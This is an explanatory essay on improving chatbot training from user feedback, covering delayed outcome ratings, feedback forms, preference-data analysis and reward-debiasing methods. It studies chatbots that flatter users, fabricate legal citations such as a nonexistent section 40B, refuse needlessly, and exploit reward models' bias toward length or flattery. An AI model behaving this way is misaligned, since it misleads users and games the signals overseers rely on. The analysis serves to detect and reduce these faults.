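Sources can also reduce follow-up questions, which are another form of feedback. People in that experiment asked more of them when they disagreed with the AI, but explanations and sources made them less willing to ask. Of the follow-up questions, 43.8% concerned answers with neither explanations nor sources, and 12.3% concerned answers with both. A drop in follow-ups after a product adds sources might mean that people are better informed, or only that the answers look more complete.

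Showing the relevant sentence beside the claim would probably work better than a link, since it saves a click and a search. If the section doesn't exist, the product can tell the user that it found no match. But the tenant could read a genuine section on repairs and still misunderstand whether it lets her withhold rent.

### Asking again after the advice has been used

A rating given straight after an answer partly reflects what the user expects to happen. If the chatbot has made her too optimistic, her rating will be too high. If she is asked after she has acted on the advice, she can rate it by what actually happened.

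In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a simulated shop to test this. They trained one small Llama model on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on ratings given after the outcome. A larger language model played the customers and simulated the outcomes. Then 200 people each used one of the two chatbots to choose a product that met a requirement, such as an 8K screen. They rated the service after deciding and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

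| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, but slightly higher for the chatbot that people later regretted trusting. A developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

The simulation works because it bases the outcome on the actual product rather than on the chatbot's description of it. A false claim about the screen can raise the customer's hopes, but the same product still arrives. To simulate the tenant's case in the same way, a developer would need a simulator with the correct housing law. If the simulator contained the same legal mistake as the chatbot's answer, the tenant would appear to win her case.

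The participants also learned the outcome within the same session. Real consequences may take months, and by then many people will have forgotten the conversation or won't reply. Sharma, McCain and colleagues point out that people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Most of the users they identified as having acted on false beliefs still held those beliefs. The absence of regret is therefore weak evidence that the advice was good.

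Outcomes also depend on more than the answer, so the tenant may rate bad advice highly if she stops paying and her landlord never notices, or rate good advice badly if she follows it and the boiler stays broken. A low rating after she loses in court doesn't show whether she relied on the invented section or on the praise for her plan. A delayed question works better if it covers what she did and which part of the answer she relied on, as well as her satisfaction.

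### What no question can reveal

Suppose a real section and an invented one look the same to the tenant, and she knows nothing that would help her tell them apart. Her reply can depend only on what she sees and knows, so for any question

P(reply | invented) = P(reply | real)

By Bayes' rule, her reply doesn't change the odds that the section is invented. If those odds were 1 to 9 before she replied, they are still 1 to 9 afterwards, and ten more such questions wouldn't change them either.

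Only new information can change this, and if the user can't get it, someone else has to. A program can look up the section in an official copy of the act. If the section exists, the developer needs someone who knows housing law to judge whether it supports the advice. The developer can check for suspected flattery or a needless refusal by running the tests that define those faults. An expert may even need to check a request to cut something, in case the cut would remove a warning like the one about eviction.

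A second language model can't safely replace these checks. Don-Yehiya's judge was tested on real conversations where only the revision that used the user's feedback had resolved the complaint. It preferred that revision 34% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. These figures are rough, because people often disagreed with the automated test of whether a real complaint had been resolved. The researchers also found that a model was worse at judging corrections it couldn't have made itself. An automated checker is therefore more trustworthy when it examines what the AI did than when it gives its own opinion.

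Checkers must also examine some answers that users liked. An undetected fabrication is at least as likely to be there as among the complaints.

### How much to ask, and who replies

Longer forms take more time, and some of the extra questions can be wasted. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, the 2024 study of image generators, timed people as they compared images. An overall judgement took 53 seconds on average, while the eight questions about particular qualities took 186 seconds in total. Some of those questions yielded almost no information. For example, people were unsure 98.6% of the time when asked which image was funnier.

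The study also tested the effect of asking about the wrong qualities. The researchers defined a "good" image by three known qualities. A reward model that learned those three did better than one trained only on the overall verdict. Adding irrelevant qualities brought little further benefit, and learning only irrelevant ones made the model much worse. An AI system, not people, gave the detailed scores, so the experiment is better evidence about choosing the right questions than about human raters. For chatbots, it suggests that a few questions tied to known remedies are better than a long list.

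Length also affects who answers. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues note that fewer than 4% of the conversations in WildFeedback contained any feedback, even though people could just type it. They acknowledge that their own demanding trial probably attracted unusually willing participants.

Suppose 1,000 users are unhappy about fabrications they have noticed, and another 1,000 about refusals. With a one-tap choice between "false" and "no answer", 10% of each group reply, which gives 100 reports of each. The developer then replaces the choice with a form that requires the user to mark a passage. Now 4% of the first group reply, but only 1% of the second, because a refusal has little to mark. The developer receives 40 detailed reports of fabrication and 10 of refusal, and might conclude that fabrication is four times as common. (The rates are invented.)

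The longer form is useful for diagnosis, but the short one gives a better count. A product can use both by making the first question a single tap and the rest optional. It can also show each user just one optional question, chosen at random, so the developer gets answers to every question without asking any user all of them. This doesn't remove the bias from people who never reply. To measure that bias, the developer would have to pay a random sample of users to complete the form, or have experts examine a random sample of conversations.

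### A specimen form

The following form is for a version of the broken-boiler answer that includes both a history of tenancy law and a warning about eviction. In this example, section 40B, which the answer cites, doesn't exist, and the tenant must keep paying. Nobody has tested this form, but each question has a separate purpose.

| Question | Reply | Change to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Did you get an answer to your question? | Yes | None |
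| | No | If a checker confirms that the model could have answered, add a pair that prefers the same text with "No, you still have to pay" at the start |
| Is anything here false? | Yes, and she marks section 40B | After a program fails to find the section, label that sentence as fabricated and leave the others alone |
| | No | None, because her belief doesn't make the section real |
| | Can't tell | None yet, but check this answer sooner |
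| What would you cut? | The history of tenancy law | Add a pair that prefers the answer without it, labelled as a judgement of length |
| | The warning about eviction | None, because an expert finds that she needs it |
| | Nothing | None |
| Which opening do you prefer? (One has the compliment, the other a neutral sentence of equal length) | Neutral | Add a pair that differs only in the opening, labelled as a judgement of tone |
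| | Compliment | Record her taste in tone, but keep it out of any score for accuracy |
| Three months later: did you follow the advice, and what happened? | She stopped paying and her landlord sued | Have an expert check the advice, then label the part she relied on |
| | She stopped paying and nothing happened | None, because she may have been lucky |

Only the first question is required. If the tenant presses thumbs-down and closes the form, the AI's answer goes into the queue for checking, and the reward model is not trained on it until someone has found the fault.

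## Separating failures in feedback already collected

A better form only improves feedback collected after it is introduced. Companies already hold years of ratings, comparisons and chat logs, most with no reason given. They often have the answers too, so an engineer can look up section 40B or ask the model the tenant's question again with the opposite opinion attached. These checks can show which of the four faults the answer had, but not which one led the tenant to give it a thumbs-down. To infer users' reasons, researchers have looked at what users wrote next and at patterns across thousands of ratings.

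### Classifying follow-up messages

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini sort users' follow-up messages into the categories of Don-Yehiya and colleagues. To test the model's sorting, they labelled every follow-up in 109 conversations by hand. The conversations came from LMSYS, where people mostly try out and compare chatbots, and WildChat, where people use a free chatbot for everyday tasks.

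With an earlier prompt, GPT-4o-mini put 22% of the messages in the right category. A new prompt with worked examples raised this to 49%, but the model still found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but even perfect labels in this scheme would rarely show what was wrong with the answer.

A developer can also classify the answers. Liu, Zhang and Choi grouped similar answers to find the refusals, which made up about 2.5% of the answers they sampled from LMSYS and under 1% of those from WildChat. Refusals were about as common among answers that drew complaints as among others. Few of the complaints in these logs were therefore about outright refusals, even though "censorship" was the second most common frustration in the survey of chatbot users. People who get a refusal may leave instead of arguing,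 which leaves no complaint in the log to classify.

Praise needs sorting too. In LMSYS, some users praised the model for going along with requests it should have refused, often to encourage it to continue. Rewarding all praise would train the model to comply with such requests.

### Finding the reasons behind preferences

Many comparisons have no follow-up message, only two answers and a choice. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of written principles that would explain the choices. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by a list of principles that people wrote. Their method works backwards from the judgements to the list:

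1. A language model reads each pair and proposes reasons for the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups reasons that mean nearly the same thing.
3. It keeps one reason from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant.
5. The program keeps the principles whose votes best match people's choices.

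In one test, researchers reversed every label in a dataset, so that people seemed to prefer the worse answers. Without any principles to follow, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. When given principles learned from 65 pairs of answers, it agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs. The principles had therefore captured something about the data that the model wouldn't have assumed.

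On real data, the method can estimate how people react to particular faults. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, chose the "overly lengthy" answer 57% of the time but the "overly general and vague" one only 27% of the time. The figures for the PRISM dataset were almost the same. So people comparing two answers seem to punish vagueness much more than length. However, GPT-4o-mini decided which answers were vague, and it may have applied that label to answers that were poor in other ways.

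The method can also reveal disagreements that an average would hide. It inferred a preference for concise answers from 30 comparisons by one group of PRISM participants. It often inferred a preference for more detail from another group's 80 comparisons, so a single score for length would suit neither group.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the differences between the two answers in each pair. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such lists down into a few recurring features, then expresses each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model reads the pairs in which a feature is strongest and writes a description of it, which the researchers keep only if it also fits new pairs.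 Finally, a regression estimates how each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length stays the same.

Several of the features they found relate to evasion or flattery.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Closest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 | Policy refusal |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | Abstention or vagueness |
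| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Gives advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 | Needless question, avoided |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | Policy refusal or vagueness |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 | Possibly flattery |

Predicting people's choices from these features gave about two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that an ordinary reward model achieved. The features also recovered some of the reasons people gave. In one dataset where annotators explained their choices in writing, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four features picked at random.

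But a feature can merge failures just as a complaint does. The feature "Expresses uncertainty or deflects" covers both an honest "I don't know" and a dodge. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on this data may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, even though people may only have wanted an answer where one was possible.

They also used the refusal feature to repair the data. They read the LMArena pairs in which it was strongest and found that the refusals were mostly correct and that people had voted for the unsafe alternative. They reversed the labels on 1,000 of these pairs and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other scores barely changed. The feature detects refusals whether or not they are justified, so a developer who reversed the labels without reading the pairs could end up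 rewarding needless refusals.

The main failure this method misses is fabrication. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. For example, an invented section of a housing act reads much like a real one.

The internal activity of a language model may carry more information about truth. *SparseRM* (2025) examined the ten features of Gemma-2-9b-it that were most useful for telling preferred from rejected answers on TruthfulQA. It linked four of them to judging whether a statement is correct, including one labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks". Such features could help with popular myths that the model has learned are false. They are much less likely to help with section 40B if the act was not in the model's training data. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) also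 lists factual accuracy among the qualities its features capture, but one of its examples is a feature for structured, analytical content such as calculations and code, which wrong answers can also contain.

Both methods find correlations. Findeis and colleagues point out that several different lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well, and that people may not have had any of them in mind. The list a developer gets also depends on the method. When Movva and colleagues compared the two methods, the principles from *Inverse Constitutional AI* tended to be broader and missed LMArena users' dislike of refusals.

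### Scoring against written criteria

A developer can replace the single reward with a list of criteria, which is easier to inspect. If a learned list includes "select the longer answer", the developer can delete that line and have a language model judge new answers by the rest. Findeis and colleagues caution that the remaining criteria may be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, in which case the judge has to interpret them. If one criterion favours detail and another brevity, the judge makes the trade-off, and it is hidden from the developer again.

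A developer can avoid this by scoring each criterion separately and combining the scores with explicit weights. Findeis and colleagues describe one such model, by Go and colleagues (2024), which scores 13 fixed features and sets their weights by regression. A developer can see from the weights how much a point of accuracy counts relative to a point of brevity, and can change them.

However, separate scores don't solve the problem of omitted causes. If the list has no criterion for accuracy, and accurate answers tend to be longer, the regression will still attribute some of the benefit of accuracy to length. Adding the criterion helps only if the judge can apply it, and to score "every section cited exists", the judge needs access to the act.

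### Removing length or flattery from the score

Another approach keeps the learned reward but tries to remove an unwanted influence from it. An early method, *ODIN* (2024), gives the reward model a length score and a quality score, whose sum is trained to predict people's choices. Training also pushes the length score to track the number of words and the quality score to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then trains the chatbot on the quality score alone. The paper reports that this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and produced better chatbots at a given answer length.

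This removes too much if good answers tend to be longer. In the invented example used earlier, satisfaction equals helpfulness minus 0.1 for every hundred words, and helpfulness rises by 0.3 on average with each extra hundred words. If the reward model can judge helpfulness, the two scores should come out as

quality score = helpfulness − 0.3 × length

length score = 0.2 × length

with length in hundreds of words. They add up to the user's satisfaction, as they should. But without the length score, a hundred words of added advice must raise helpfulness by more than 0.3 to earn any reward, while a user would already be better off at anything above 0.1. If the tenant's eviction warning falls between those figures, training will remove it even though she is better off with it.

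Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from the more precise goal that changing only the unwanted feature should not change an answer's score. Checking this directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in that feature, which ordinary data doesn't contain. They therefore sort the answers into groups, for instance by length, and penalise the reward model if the distribution of scores differs between groups.

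They acknowledge this condition is necessary but not sufficient. A reward model could favour padding in answers about medicine and excessive brevity in answers about law, and the two errors could cancel in the overall distribution. The condition can also remove real quality, as in the example above. They tested a second version that applies the condition separately to preferred and rejected answers. This version allows preferred answers to be longer on average, but it may preserve a bias if people preferred those answers because of their length.

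To test flattery, Wang and colleagues used questions in which the user tentatively suggests an answer. They added "Yes, you are right" to the preferred answer 80% of the time and to the rejected one the other 20%, so that the phrase predicted which answer was preferred. They report that their method reduced the resulting bias. However, the users' suggestions were always correct, and a program can easily find a fixed phrase. Agreement with a false belief has no fixed wording, so a developer would first have to identify it, probably by asking the question again without the user's opinion.

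Both of these methods, like retraining on counterexamples, require the developer to name the unwanted feature in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a method designed to avoid this requirement. It splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one of them. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while training also changes the representation to make those predictions fail. Two more terms in the objective each limit how much information one of the parts carries, and a third helps the parts together preserve the original representation.

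They report more accurate reward models, better chatbots and less sensitivity to length and flattery. But it isn't obvious from the objective why the method should remove a bias that raters share. If raters reliably reward flattery, then flattery helps predict their preferences, and training should move it into the part that determines the reward. The limit on information may discard weak or redundant cues, which could explain the improvement. *ODIN* notes that, more generally, separating such factors without labels is impossible unless one makes assumptions about the model and the data. A developer who doesn't name the unwanted feature is relying on those assumptions.

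### Placing the correction where the error occurred

A rating of a whole conversation doesn't show which step went wrong. The problem is worse for coding agents, whose sessions can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, one bad step among hundreds has little effect on the final reward.

Cursor therefore writes a short hint and inserts it just before the faulty message. For example, if the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the wrong tool and more likely to choose a valid one. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, but only for that message. The ordinary reward for the whole session still applies. Cursor used this method for coding style and communication as well as tool errors.

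The method resembles the one by Kleine Buening and colleagues that learns from a user's next message, except that Cursor constructs the hints. Its post doesn't say that the hints come from complaints, though in principle they could. In the answer to the tenant, a developer could insert "Don't praise the user's character" before the opening and "The act has no section 40B" before the citation. The hint about praise wouldn't change the legal advice. The hint about the act would make the model less likely to cite section 40B, but it might invent another section, because the hint supplies a missing fact without teaching the model to check.

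Someone still has to diagnose each fault before writing the hint. Cursor gives no figures for the effect of the hints alone. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from deeplearning.ai, says the training also rewarded brevity and elegance, so any improvement in how the agent communicates may have come partly from those rewards.

### Do the details of a complaint help?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether the details of users' objections are useful. To test this, Liu, Zhang and Choi took questions whose answers had drawn an objection and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one again in two ways, once using only the question and once also using the first answer and the objection. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7b, to imitate one kind of answer or the other, using 20,000 conversations each time.

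They then tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. GPT-4 scored the answers.

| Training data and model | MT-Bench, without objections | MT-Bench, with objections | WildBench, without objections | WildBench, with objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
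| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the objections in training improved three of the four MT-Bench scores but lowered all four WildBench scores. Vicuna had scored 26.0 on WildBench before any of this training, and it scored lower after learning from the objections.

One explanation the paper suggests is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, while training on objections teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes. This is plausible because the training data pairs the original question with the revised answer, so the model learns to give that answer before anyone has objected. Someone who only asked for pasta may then get the vegan recipe that another user wanted.

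Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 1,000 real cases in which a user had complained about an answer and had models revise the answer, without any additional training. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the complaint 70% of the time when it wasn't given the complaint and 89% of the time when it was. The smaller Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%.

These results are compatible with those of Liu, Zhang and Choi, because a complaint can help a model fix one answer without improving its answers to other questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also filtered out complaints that reflected only one user's wishes, whereas the training experiment did not.

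The improvement on real complaints is also less certain than it looks. The automated test checks whether the revision did what the user wanted, which favours a model that has read the complaint. Suppose the tenant wrongly insists that a real section doesn't exist, and the model deletes it. The test also checks for new errors, but it could still count this flattery as a success. Human annotators agreed only weakly with the test on real complaints (kappa of 0.24).

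The figures also give little information about verbosity or flattery, because the filter's instructions list "Make it shorter" and a dislike of the model's tone as examples of subjective feedback to discard. Such complaints may well be matters of taste, but some identify real padding or flattery.

The experiment with planted errors avoids most of these problems because the researchers knew what was wrong. Giving Qwen3-8B only the word "wrong" produced about a third of the benefit of telling it the fix, and naming the problem produced only about half.

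A reason menu can at best name the problem, and in these figures that seems to add little to a thumbs-down. This may be because every planted error was a false or missing detail, such as a wrong name, a reversed condition or an omitted step, and "wrong" describes all of these fairly well. Naming the fault would probably have helped more if it could equally have been flattery or excessive length.

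Telling a model only that an answer is wrong may sometimes do harm, because the model may change a part that was right. When the planted error swapped a cause and its effect, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 84.8% of the answers with no feedback and 79.6% after being told only that the answer was wrong. There were only about 100 such cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### When the judge prefers the unrepaired answer

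Developers often use a language model to compare answers because people are slow and expensive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare revisions that Gemini 3 Flash made with and without the user's complaint. On real complaints, it chose the revision made without the complaint 55% of the time and the one made with it 33% of the time. The rest were ties.

Preferring the revision made without the complaint could be reasonable when both revisions had fixed the problem, but the judge usually preferred it even when only the revision made with the complaint had fixed it. Training on preference pairs labeled by this judge would mostly teach the model to ignore the complaint.

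Style may explain part of this. Revisions of the planted errors made with feedback had relatively more corrections to content, and fewer changes to tone, concision and formatting, than those made without it. The researchers then took the answers that had been polished but still contained the error and revised each again, once with feedback and once without. In 123 cases only the version with feedback fixed the error, but the judge chose that version just 34% of the time.

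Biased evaluation could explain one result from Liu, Zhang and Choi, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect. Liu, Zhang and Choi also used a reward model to compare the two kinds of new answer directly. The answer written with the objection won 48% of the time when the reward model could see the objection and only 19% when it couldn't. The 19% isn't necessarily a mistake, because an answer adapted to a later request may be a worse reply to the original question.

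Bias in the judge explains the training results less well. GPT-4 judged answers on both benchmarks with the same instructions, yet training on the objections mostly raised scores on one and lowered them on the other. The bias might be stronger on difficult questions, since judges did worse on errors they couldn't have fixed themselves. Testing this would require people to score the trained models' answers on WildBench.

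### What existing data can't show

No analysis can separate two causes that always occur together in the data. Suppose every answer in a company's logs that contains an invented citation is also long, every other answer is short, and users rate the long ones 2 points lower. If fabrication costs *a* points and length costs *b*, the data shows only that

a + b = 2

The drop in ratings could be due entirely to fabrication, entirely to length, or to any mixture of the two. A reward model that penalizes only length will fit the ratings perfectly and then give high scores to short fabrications. More ratings of similar answers won't separate the two faults. The developer needs ratings of answers with only one fault, such as a short answer with an invented citation.

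Causes that nearly always occur together can in principle be separated, but doing so takes more data. In an ordinary regression, separating the effects of two features with correlation ρ takes about 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much data as it would if they were uncorrelated, or about ten times as much when ρ is 0.95.

Another limit of comparisons is that they reveal a preference only where the two answers differ. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those people express in it. If both answers praise the tenant equally, her choice can't show what she thinks of praise. A developer can check for this before paying for ratings by looking at how the answers in each pair differ.

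Ratings also don't reveal failures that nobody noticed, so the only evidence of them is in the stored answers. A program could look up every section those answers cite, and the developer could then correct the labels.
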